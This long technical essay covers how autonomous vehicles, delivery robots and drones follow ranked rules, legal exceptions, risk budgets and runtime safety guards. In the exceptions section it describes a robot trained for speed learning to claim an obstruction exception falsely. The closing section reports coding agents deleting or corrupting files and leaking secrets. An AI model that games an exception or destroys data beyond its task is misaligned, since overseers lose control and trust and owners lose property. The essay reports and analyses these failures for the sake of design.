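In one of their experiments, changing a single ranking changed which vehicle the car hit. They made the planner register two vehicles appearing 12 metres ahead, one of them coming the wrong way up the car's own lane. The car was doing 9.5 m/s and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding other collisions, a ranking that protects the company in court, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

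### The German rules on people, animals and property

Censi and colleagues thought that putting human safety first was the only part of the ranking beyond dispute. They thought national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate. Germany has partly done this.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, published ethical rules for automated traffic. Under these rules, when a dangerous situation is unavoidable, the system must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. According to Insurance Journal's (2017) summary of the ministry's statement, the software must choose whatever hurts people least and may not consider their age, sex or physical condition.

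Germany put part of such a ranking into law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), an autonomous vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to human life. If injury is also unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

The same act partly resolves the parked-van question. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself into a "minimal risk state", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. So for the company's driverless van, German law ranks obeying the traffic code above avoiding delay, however long the delay.

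The German order has only a few levels. It puts people above everything else but doesn't rank animals against property, so it doesn't settle what a van should do if it must hit either a dog or a garden wall. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the same pair as the example of two rules that cannot be compared. The company can still rank them for its own fleet, and would be wise to do so in writing because people will ask it to explain the choice if a van hits a dog.

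### Constitutions written from data

Legislators can't rank every pair of household objects a robot might damage. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to derive rules from examples instead. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes their ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether the models that control robots can distinguish desirable instructions from undesirable ones.

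The benchmark has three kinds of question. For the first, the team took frames from videos of homes and offices, had a language model suggest a dangerous addition such as a chainsaw, and had an image generator add it. The language model then wrote contexts and instructions for the new picture. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the table. The second kind covers injuries and is drawn from hospital reports. The third consists of dilemmas, some based on science fiction. The benchmark has about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of the 2,273 in the validation set and none of those in the training set.

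The model wrote rules from the same material, and the team assembled them into "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of a model's prompt. A model given the best constitution agreed with human judgment 84.3 per cent of the time, more than with constitutions written by people or with none. The team also had the model look for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amend the rule. This raised agreement for one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

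Even the best result disagrees with people on about one question in six. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and current models would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that hospital reports describe injuries rather than property damage, so a high score is only weak evidence about property and almost none about noise. Most of the questions are about whether an instruction is undesirable, which is easier to judge than which of two undesirable things to do.

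The story that introduced Asimov's laws is about that harder problem. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place, but circles it endlessly because its duty to obey and its duty to protect itself are in balance. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone in, because obedience ranks above self-protection. But Asimov's characters had given the laws adjustable strengths, so Speedy was in effect computing a weighted sum in which the two duties cancelled out.

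### Necessity and other exceptions

Courts have long dealt with people who broke a rule for a good reason. Under the defence of necessity, defendants admit the act and argue that they had no reasonable alternative. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code. D'Amato and colleagues set out Florida's version of the defence. The defendant must reasonably have believed that there was a danger of significant harm to a person, and must not have intentionally caused that danger. The harm must have been real and imminent, and the defendant must have acted to avoid it, with no other reasonable way to do so. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm done.

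D'Amato and colleagues turned this into four conditions for an automated vehicle. It may set a traffic rule aside if a collision is imminent, it can't avoid the collision lawfully, it predicts that obeying would cause more harm, and it breaches no duty of care to anyone else. The last condition stops the car from saving one person by endangering another. They keep the prediction simple by counting any collision as harm, whatever its severity.

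None of this helps the robot behind the van, because a late parcel endangers nobody. However, some traffic codes let a driver cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, such as a double-parked vehicle in D'Amato and colleagues' example. Where the town's code has such a clause, the robot can check for oncoming traffic and pass lawfully, so for this most common version of the problem, reading the law closely helps more than any ranking of the rules. There is no comparable exception for crossing the lawn, unless the owner gives permission or the robot has to swerve to avoid a person.

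Exceptions are also risky because a system may learn to claim them when they don't apply. Suppose the engineers train the robot to deliver quickly and also let it judge what counts as an obstruction. A van waiting at a red light looks much like a parked one, and if the robot calls it an obstruction, the robot is allowed to overtake and arrives sooner. Training will then reward the robot for finding obstructions. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each decision may look plausible in the log.

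The same problem arises in emergencies. A robot that takes blind corners too fast will regularly be unable to stop in time and have to swerve across somebody's garden. By then the swerve is necessary, and D'Amato and colleagues accept that a vehicle should still avoid the injury even if it created the danger, though its owner may lose the defence. The company therefore has to check how the robot approaches the corner rather than the swerve itself.

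A component that is not rewarded for speed should decide whether an exception applies. Each use of an exception should produce a record of which rule the robot broke and why, just as a defendant who pleads necessity first admits breaking the rule. The company can also compare how often robots use an exception with how often inspectors find that it applies. If inspectors find that 10 of every 100 stopped vans on a route are parked, but the robots classify 40 of every 100 as obstructions, the robots' definition of an obstruction has become too broad. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, likewise tie permission to break traffic rules to transparency, with speeding and mounting the pavement as their test cases.

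Instructions from the police are a different sort of exception, since an officer directing traffic generally overrides signs and lights. The robot must obey the officer but not everyone who wears a reflective jacket, because an impostor could send it onto the lawn. The scheduling agent has the same problem when someone claiming to be from the police emails to ask for a customer's address. In both cases a person at the company should confirm any unusual order through a channel the sender doesn't control. But an officer directing traffic round an accident can't wait for a phone call, so the robot needs a default, such as stopping or following the other vehicles at walking pace.

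### Small risks that add up

All these methods assume that the planner knows what each option will do. In practice it has only probabilities. Suppose the company forbids any manoeuvre with more than a 5 per cent chance of putting a wheel on a lawn. The robot makes ten deliveries, each with a 1 per cent chance, and the rule allows every one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one damaged lawn is:

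1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The rule permits each delivery on its own, but it would have forbidden the whole round if the planner had treated it as one manoeuvre, even though the robot does exactly the same things either way. A designer could also make any risky manoeuvre acceptable by cutting it into short enough pieces.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, argues that absolutist moral theories have no acceptable way to handle uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier will prevent it. The skier may be a murderer or may know nothing about the danger. An absolutist who holds that one must never kill the innocent has to decide how sure of the skier's guilt to be before shooting. Requiring certainty would rule out shooting even when the skier is almost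 certainly a murderer, so the absolutist allows it when the chance of innocence is below some threshold. If a second skier threatens another ten people, and each skier's chance of innocence is just under the threshold, each shooting is allowed on its own, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is over the threshold. Michael Huemer extended the problem in 2010 to any theory that gives one consideration strict priority over another, which would include a strict order of rules.

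Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that such prohibitions protect individuals. Each skier's claim depends on the probability that this skier is innocent, and nobody has a claim based on the combined probability. The same reasoning can be applied to lawns. If the ten deliveries pass ten gardens, each owner bears a 1 per cent risk and the rule treats each of them properly, but if they all pass the same garden, its owner bears the whole 9.6 per cent. The company should therefore add up risk for each owner, much as it keeps a noise budget for each house. The reply helps less with wildlife or a river, where no individual holds the claim.

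Another solution is to judge the whole course of action. The company could allow a 5 per cent risk for the full round, which leaves about 0.5 per cent for each of ten equal deliveries. Barrington's proposal to round more finely as risk accumulates works on the same principle. The drawback is that the tenth delivery may be forbidden only because of the first nine. That looks strange in a moral rule, though budgets and the limit of 40 flights a night work the same way. For a lawn or a flowerbed, the company can also concede the objection, since nobody needs the rule to be absolute.

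Wongpiromsarn adds risk to rulebooks by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. Risk below the threshold counts as zero, and above it only the excess counts. This also makes the strict order less sensitive to tiny differences, because options that are all safe enough under the top rule tie and can then be ranked by lower rules.

In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches people on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first, keeping to the lane second, and traffic flow and comfort last, with no ranking between those two. If the car holds its speed, the chance of hitting somebody is 0.1 per cent. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 per cent, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. Braking hard to a stop or moving one metre out of the lane removes the risk.

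If the company tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car's best choice is to hold its speed. If the limit is stricter, the car moves over when the lane rule allows a deviation of a metre and brakes hard when it doesn't. The ranking of the rules is the same in every case, so the people who set the thresholds have as much influence as the people who rank the rules.

Those thresholds apply to one trajectory at a time, so the company has to set them based on the number of encounters its whole fleet will have.

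## Keeping a system within its limits while it acts

A pavement robot with a complete, well-ranked set of rules can still drive onto a lawn if nothing applies those rules to its movements. Engineers can impose a limit in five places: the hardware, the map, the robot's training, its planner, or a separate component that checks each action just before the robot carries it out. They often combine several because each depends on different assumptions.

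| Where the limit sits | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (speed governor) | The motor never drives the robot above a set speed | One figure suits every place | It can't follow a lower local limit |
| Map (geofence) | The robot plans no route into a marked area | The map is current and the position accurate | Someone marks an area while the robot is inside it |
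| Training | Low average damage in familiar situations | Real streets resemble the training | Unfamiliar scenes and rare, large losses |
| Planner | Every accepted plan keeps the rules, according to the planner's predictions | The predictions are right and the machine follows the plan | No plan keeps every rule, or the machine drifts |
| Separate checker | No action that it recognises as a violation goes ahead | The sensor data are right and a safe alternative exists | It has the same blind spots as the planner, or stops the machine in a bad place |

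### Governors and geofences

A speed governor limits the motor itself, so if the engineers set it at 6 km/h, no software error can drive the robot faster under its own power. But the robot must slow to 4 km/h outside the school, and a fixed cap of 4 km/h would apply on every street, stretching a 3 km trip from 30 minutes to 45. A motor cap also can't stop the robot from speeding up down a steep hill unless it controls the brakes too. The company should therefore set the governor at the highest speed any rule allows and leave the lower limits to software.

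A geofence is a boundary on the map that the software stops the robot from crossing, and it is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, engineers have to draw the boundary 3 metres inside the real one. On a pavement 2 metres wide, that leaves the robot nowhere to drive, so it needs cameras or better positioning to stay out of gardens. Drones have more room but must brake early. At 15 m/s, a drone that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, so with the same position error it must start braking about 40 metres before the edge of its corridor. Permissions on the scheduling agent's accounts limit it in a similar way.

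Regulators can draw such boundaries too. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), and Waymo took them off freeways in all its markets. A permanent boundary like this is easy to obey, but a fire brigade can set one up around a burning building without warning, and a car already inside it needs a rule for getting out.

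### Training with a damage budget

Engineers often describe a task for a learning robot as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as damage, and a budget d:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. The theory is old, and Eitan Altman's textbook on it appeared in 1999. The usual way to train with such a budget is still to turn the constraint into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and maximise

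E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

After each round of training, the program adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + step × (average cost − d), but never below zero

Consider the flowerbed shortcut again, worth 0.60 to the robot, with a budget of 0.1 trampled beds per trip. The penalty for trampling a bed starts at 0.50, which is less than the shortcut is worth, so the robot tramples a bed on every trip in the first round. This is 0.9 beds per trip over budget. With a step of 0.2, the penalty rises by 0.18 to 0.68, and the robot goes around the bed. It is now 0.1 under budget, so the penalty falls by 0.02 a round until the robot takes the shortcut again. One round of trampling raises the penalty as much as nine rounds without trampling lower it, so in the long run the robot tramples one bed in ten trips, which is exactly the budget.

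If a noon deadline raises the value of the shortcut to 0.90, the adjustable penalty rises above 0.90 and the damage returns to one bed in ten trips, which a fixed penalty could not achieve. But the penalty adjusts only during training. If the engineers freeze it at 0.68 and deploy the robot, the first urgent parcel will make the shortcut worthwhile again.

The robot also uses its whole budget, because using more of it allows more shortcuts. Setting d to zero doesn't solve this neatly, because the penalty can then never fall. If every route carries some small risk, the penalty keeps rising until the robot stays in the depot.

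### What an average hides

Suppose one robot tramples one garden bed on every tenth trip, while another makes 99 trips without damage and destroys ten beds on the hundredth. Both average 0.1 beds per trip and stay within the budget, but only the second destroys someone's whole garden in one trip.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that average performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations because rare events can account for most of the harm. One remedy is a chance constraint, which limits how often a large loss may happen. If at most one trip in a thousand may damage more than one bed, the second robot fails, because one in a hundred of its trips does. Another remedy is to limit the average damage over the worst 1 per cent of trips, a measure called conditional value at risk. This is 1 bed for the first robot and 10 for the second, so a limit of 2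 beds allows the first and rules out the second.

Both remedies need enough data to include the rare event. If each trip has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the bad one, a test of 100 trips will miss it 37 per cent of the time.

A limit learned in training also depends on the street resembling what the system saw in training. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that TFv6, a neural network that drives a simulated car, completed 93.3 per cent of routes cleanly when the hazards looked as they had in training. It completed only 70.7 per cent cleanly when the benchmark staged the same hazards on the same roads with different objects and layouts. Training is a good way to make violations uncommon, but it is not enough on its own to enforce a firm limit.

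### Limits in the planner

Planners can apply a rule strictly or loosely. Manas and colleagues describe a strict version by Han and colleagues, in which the planner chooses from a list of manoeuvres and a database of regulations removes the unlawful ones. In a no-passing zone, for example, the list no longer includes changing lanes to overtake.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression*, from October 2026, has a looser version for planners that have learned to give each possible path a cost. An outside monitor, such as a program that checks traffic rules, rates each point of a path from 0 (no objection) to 1 (unsafe), and the planner recalculates the cost:

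new cost = (1 − rating) × learned cost + rating × maximum cost

If the maximum cost is 1, a rating of 0.5 raises a learned cost of 0.2 to 0.6, and a rating of 1 raises it to 1. Engineers can therefore add a rule without retraining the model. But this is still a soft constraint, because if every path gets the maximum cost, the planner may still pick one.

Even with a strict planner, a machine doesn't follow its plan exactly. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap in *The Constitutional Controller* by having a drone learn how inaccurately it flies. Their "constitution" is a logic program that combines the rules, an uncertain map and the sensor readings to calculate the probability that a drone at a given place and speed complies with every rule.

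In test flights, the team recorded how far the drone strayed from its intended position, then trained a neural network to predict this error from the drone's speed, heading and controller settings. They call this prediction "self-doubt". The controller averages the probability of compliance over all the places where the drone might be. If a fifth of those places are too close to an obstacle and the rest are fine, the result is 0.8, even if the intended position is legal.

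The planner then looks for the path with the lowest total of travel time and −2 ln P, where P is the probability of compliance. A P of 0.9 adds 0.21 at that point of the path, 0.5 adds 1.39 and 0.01 adds 9.2. Only a P of zero adds an infinite penalty, so the planner can accept any risk short of a certain violation if doing so saves enough time. The weight of 2 determines how much time it must save.

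The trial used a tiny quadcopter flying back and forth between two pads in a laboratory. It had to keep off red blocks, stay a set distance from yellow ones and fly below 0.8 m/s over green ones. The comparison system followed the same rules without self-doubt, and took the short central route at every speed. It crashed into yellow blocks on 11 of its 15 flights at the highest speed and on none of the other 30. The Constitutional Controller took a safer route when it needed one and didn't crash in 45 flights. When it could choose its own speed, it slowed down before the green blocks and sped up afterwards.

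This is good evidence that a machine should allow for its own errors, though a system with a true crash rate of about 6 per cent could still complete 45 flights without crashing. One drawback Kohaut and colleagues found is that their controller avoided the central route at 0.5 m/s, although the comparison system flew it every time without crashing. They don't report computing time, which could matter on a small drone that has to replan in flight, because the planner searches a grid of 270,000 combinations of position and speed.

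### Shields

Some actions break no rule themselves but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a drone has enough charge for six minutes of flight. Flying to the next customer takes four minutes, and the nearest permitted landing site is three minutes beyond that. The drone can reach the customer lawfully, but it will then have to land somewhere it isn't permitted to, such as a private garden.

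A shield prevents this by allowing an action only if the system can still stay safe afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for learning agents in 2018. Engineers build a shield by working backwards from a list of every state that breaks a rule. They add any state where every available action could lead to one already listed, and repeat this until the list stops growing. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the system off the list.

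The guarantee holds only for the model the engineers searched. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, far too many to list, so the engineers have to simplify. If their model leaves out headwinds, the drone may still run out of charge over the gardens.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does much the same for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and distance. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the version now in common use in the 2010s. Engineers choose a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and require that

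dh/dt ≥ −α × h

This lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

For a robot driving straight at a fence, h can be the distance to the fence. That distance shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away and 0.25 m/s at half a metre. Its top speed is 6 km/h, or 1.67 m/s, so the rule has no effect until the fence is 3.3 metres away. If the planner outputs a speed of 1.5 m/s at 2 metres, the controller reduces it to 1 m/s. In theory the robot keeps slowing down and never touches the fence.

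The value of α has to suit the brakes. With α at 5, the robot could keep to full speed until it was 33 centimetres away. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 70 centimetres to stop, so it would hit the fence. Engineers can avoid this by including the braking distance in h:

h = distance − v² / (2 × braking rate)

They also have to subtract any error in the distance sensor, as with the tolerance for a speed limit. If the customer's gate is in that fence, the rule needs an exception so that the robot can deliver the parcel.

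### Enforcing SLEEC rules while a robot runs

Shields and barrier functions suit limits on position and speed. The rehabilitation robot's nine SLEEC rules instead cover things like when to encourage a patient, and De Sanctis and colleagues enforce them with a separate program. The program collects the current conditions, works out which clause applies and sends the robot an instruction that overrides whatever the robot had planned.

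For the main test, a small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid, and the rules ran on a workstation connected by WiFi. The team generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct instruction for each, and the program got all 750 right. This shows that the team translated the rules into code correctly. But the tests supplied facts such as "the patient has a physical problem", so they didn't check whether the system could recognise pain, which is probably the harder part of the job.

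The program added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of that, and the rest went on processing and passing messages between components. A pavement robot at top speed travels 17 centimetres in 104 milliseconds, which matters in the last half metre before a fence, though not for a rule about waiting politely outside a mosque. The company should therefore run limits on movement in a faster component close to the motors.

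In 5,500 further tests on artificial rule sets, the delay from evaluating the rules rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, reaching about 300 milliseconds at 300 clauses. The nuTonomy engineers thought full coverage of a territory might take 200 rules. At two or three clauses each, that would be about 500 clauses and a delay of around 0.8 seconds. The software can load a new rule set while the robot is running, so the company could keep a smaller set for each district.

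De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype doesn't yet handle delays or deadlines, so the demonstration left out the rule's one-minute rest.

### Enforcing traffic rules in driving software

An early system, *REDriver* (2024), enforced Chinese traffic laws in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In replays of scenarios where Apollo had broken the law, REDriver raised the software's pass rate by 30 percentage points for a rule on changing lanes and by 35 for one on traffic lights. It could not enforce some rules, including those on overtaking and warning signals.

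Much current work only detects violations. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026) compares the logs of simulated drives with a formally verified model and leaves enforcement to future work. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) enforces a safety property by changing the commands of an adaptive cruise control so that they always satisfy it, but this covers only one function of the car.

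The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published in August 2026 covers more. It sits between TFv6 and the car's controls and leaves TFv6 unchanged. Its five rules deal with obstacles in the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. It puts throttle and brake on one scale from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full brake), and each of the first four rules sets an upper limit on the value.

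For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop:

stopping speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

With 20 metres to go and braking at 3 m/s², this speed is 11 m/s, or 39 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h is about 2.9 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling constant. If the constant is 5 m/s, the limit is −0.59, and the car must use at least 59 per cent of its braking power, whatever TFv6 proposed. The guard always picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one, so it leaves a safe command unchanged. When several rules apply, the guard follows the strictest.

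The table shows what happened on the benchmark's unfamiliar scenes, as a percentage of routes.

| Result | TFv6 alone | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Hit part of the surroundings | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

The guard made the car safer and slower. On familiar scenes, clean completions fell slightly, from 93.3 to 92.3 per cent. The completion rates for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs, so the guard may not account for the whole difference. The main results count collisions and completed routes, and show less about whether the car kept to the speed limit.

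A more serious weakness is that the guard gets most of its information from TFv6. If TFv6 misses a red light, the guard probably will too. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly avoided this problem for obstacles by using radar to detect anything solid, however TFv6 classified it. In one test, TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard caught it. Radar can't read traffic lights, though, so the company's van would need a second source for signals and signs.

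Hand-written rules also cover only the hazards somebody thought of, as Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) point out in *EvoEye*. Their monitor learns to predict collisions and retrains on its own mistakes. It runs in 2.49 milliseconds and typically gives 2.8 to 4.2 seconds of warning, enough to brake gently in a town. They measured its accuracy at a setting that gives false alarms in 5 per cent of safe frames. At ten frames a second, that would average one every two seconds, so a van can't brake for every alarm. Such a monitor could slow the van after a run of alarms, while the written rules could still stop it.

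### When stopping causes the harm

When a checker rejects an action, it has to substitute another, and most checkers brake. In one test, TFv6 planned a route into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable command, and the car stood still until time ran out. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues counted this as better than a crash, but the guard could not plan a way out. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a recovery component that tries prepared manoeuvres and checks them against fixed rules.

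On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In uncertain cases, though, a car could stop and request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law school centre, Waymo said these requests surged and created a backlog.

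*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stoppages, not cars.) In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone fetching it. In the other 4 per cent, about 64 cases, somebody had to move the car by hand.

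One of the stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had messaged the companies to avoid the area. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars that had stopped taking passengers could still block streets.

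Each car worked as designed when it stopped and requested help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the result an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service sooner.

This can happen quickly. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that Waymo's remote workers can answer ten requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars requests help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive a minute and no car waits long. If the blackout doubles the rate to once an hour, nearly 14 arrive a minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue stops growing once about 230 cars are standing in the road. A fallback that works for one car therefore fails when the same problem affects hundreds at once.

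Waymo has since updated its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. That should help in the next blackout, but its cars have since been stranded for other reasons. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes cars stuck in holiday traffic, some of them until their batteries ran out. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget reports that in November Waymo's cars were stopping at flooded junctions in San Francisco and blocking them, and the company paused its service there. Driving into floodwater and stopping in front of it both cause problems, and a rule against one makes the other more likely unless the car also has somewhere else to go.

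Driving software can also fail to get a car moving again after a stop. Apollo stops a car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it. *SafePlanner* (2026) found that if the car received a new route while waiting at a stop sign, the wall could remain and the car would never move off.

The delivery company should therefore choose a fallback for each place before a robot needs it. On a wide pavement, the robot can stop at the edge. On a crossing, it should finish crossing, and at a fire station it should keep going until it is clear of the doors. A drone can hover only while its battery lasts, so its route has to pass within reach of permitted landing sites. The company should also work out how many machines its staff can help at once, and send the rest home before requests exceed that number. Stuck machines can block one another, as Stanford CIS notes some robotaxis did in San Francisco, so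 they should move in an order that clears the street.

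## Preventing damage to property and data

A pavement robot's sensors can detect a garden wall, but not who owns it or whether the owner would mind a scratch. Software agents have a similar problem with data, because a file a company could recreate in a minute may look just like one that exists nowhere else. In both cases, someone has to decide in advance what the machine must leave alone and what it should do about things nobody has classified.

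### Objects a robot may not touch

Many robots divide the ground around them into small squares and estimate the probability that something solid occupies each one. They plan routes that avoid the squares likely to be occupied, with a margin for errors in steering and position. A wider margin makes damage less likely but blocks the robot more often. Suppose a parked bicycle sticks out 60 cm over a pavement 1.5 metres wide, leaving a gap of 90 cm. A robot 60 cm wide with a margin of 10 cm on each side needs 80 cm, so it can pass. With a margin of 20 cm on each side, it needs a metre and has to wait.

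The method works for walls, parked cars and flowerpots because they are solid. Lawns, wet cement and picnic blankets are flat, so they count as free space on this kind of map. To protect them, the robot also needs a program that labels each square by its type of surface. If the robot may drive on anything except lawns and flowerbeds, it will eventually cross something that nobody put on the list, such as a freshly painted step. Restricting it to recognised pavement, road and crossings prevents this, but it may then also stop at a pavement covered in leaves. For a slow robot that can call an operator, allowing only recognised surfaces is the better default.

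The rule for touching other people's property should state how much contact each kind of object allows, because a total ban would stop the robot from pushing open a customer's gate when it has to. The robot may not touch a parked car, but it may push a gate lightly and put its full weight on a ramp. It also needs a rule like Weld and Etzioni's restore, so that it closes the gate on the way out and the customer's dog stays in the garden.

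### What insurance claims show

Insurance claims are a useful measure of damage to other people's property, because someone thought each loss was worth claiming for. In 2024 Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a study of claims against Waymo's driverless taxis. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine claims for property damage and two for injury in 25.3 million miles. The rate of property claims was 88 per cent lower than for human drivers in Swiss Re's records. Waymo (2024) reports that the rate was also 86 per cent lower than for newer cars with features such as automatic emergency braking.

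Nine claims in 25.3 million miles is 0.36 per million miles, which implies about 3.0 per million for human drivers. With so few claims, chance alone could have made the count five or fifteen, so the true reduction was probably between 77 and 94 per cent.

Waymo and Swiss Re had earlier found 0.78 property claims per million miles over 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving, against 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers drove, which weakens the comparison. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If people drove 20 per cent further than Swiss Re assumed, their rate would fall to 2.72, and Waymo's would still be 71 per cent lower.

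Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a June paper on what insurers should charge when a fleet moves into new conditions, still cites the 25.3-million-mile study.

The closest thing to a follow-up study came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, and it counted crashes rather than claims. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers estimated which of the crashes that companies had reported to federal regulators a human driver would have had to report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

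Single-vehicle crashes are probably the most relevant to property damage, since they often involve a car hitting a wall or a pole. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 85 per cent fewer of these per mile than human drivers. For all crashes, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven little. Waymo's cars also kept to slower roads. Jacobs notes that half their crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

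The IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes and kept only 22 per cent of them. They had to discard the minor ones because people rarely report scrapes, but a pavement robot is likely to do this kind of damage, such as scraping a gatepost.

*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, still lacks credible data on how often automated vehicles cause losses, why, and what the repairs cost. NAMIC argues that insurers can't price automated miles differently from human ones without those figures. Europe may produce some of the data, since Waymo has hired Allianz to develop fleet insurance and claims handling for its planned service in Germany, according to *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026).

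The delivery company should check whether its insurance policy covers its robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard motor, property and liability policies don't usually cover the risks of robots and self-driving cars. The company will also have too few claims of its own to learn much from them. Twenty pavement robots that each cover 10 miles a day, 300 days a year, travel 60,000 miles a year. At Waymo's rate, they would produce one property claim in about 47 years, and even at ten times that rate, one in nearly five years. The company should therefore log every contact, however slight, and inspect a sample of routes for damage the sensors missed.

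### Lost files and databases

For a software agent, property means files, databases and money. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described attacks that had been shown to work, and 83 described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

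Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44 per cent involved overwriting or otherwise corrupting files, 39 per cent involved deletion and 17 per cent involved leaked secrets such as passwords. In 42 per cent, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the losses were wholly or partly unrecoverable, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent were easy to undo.

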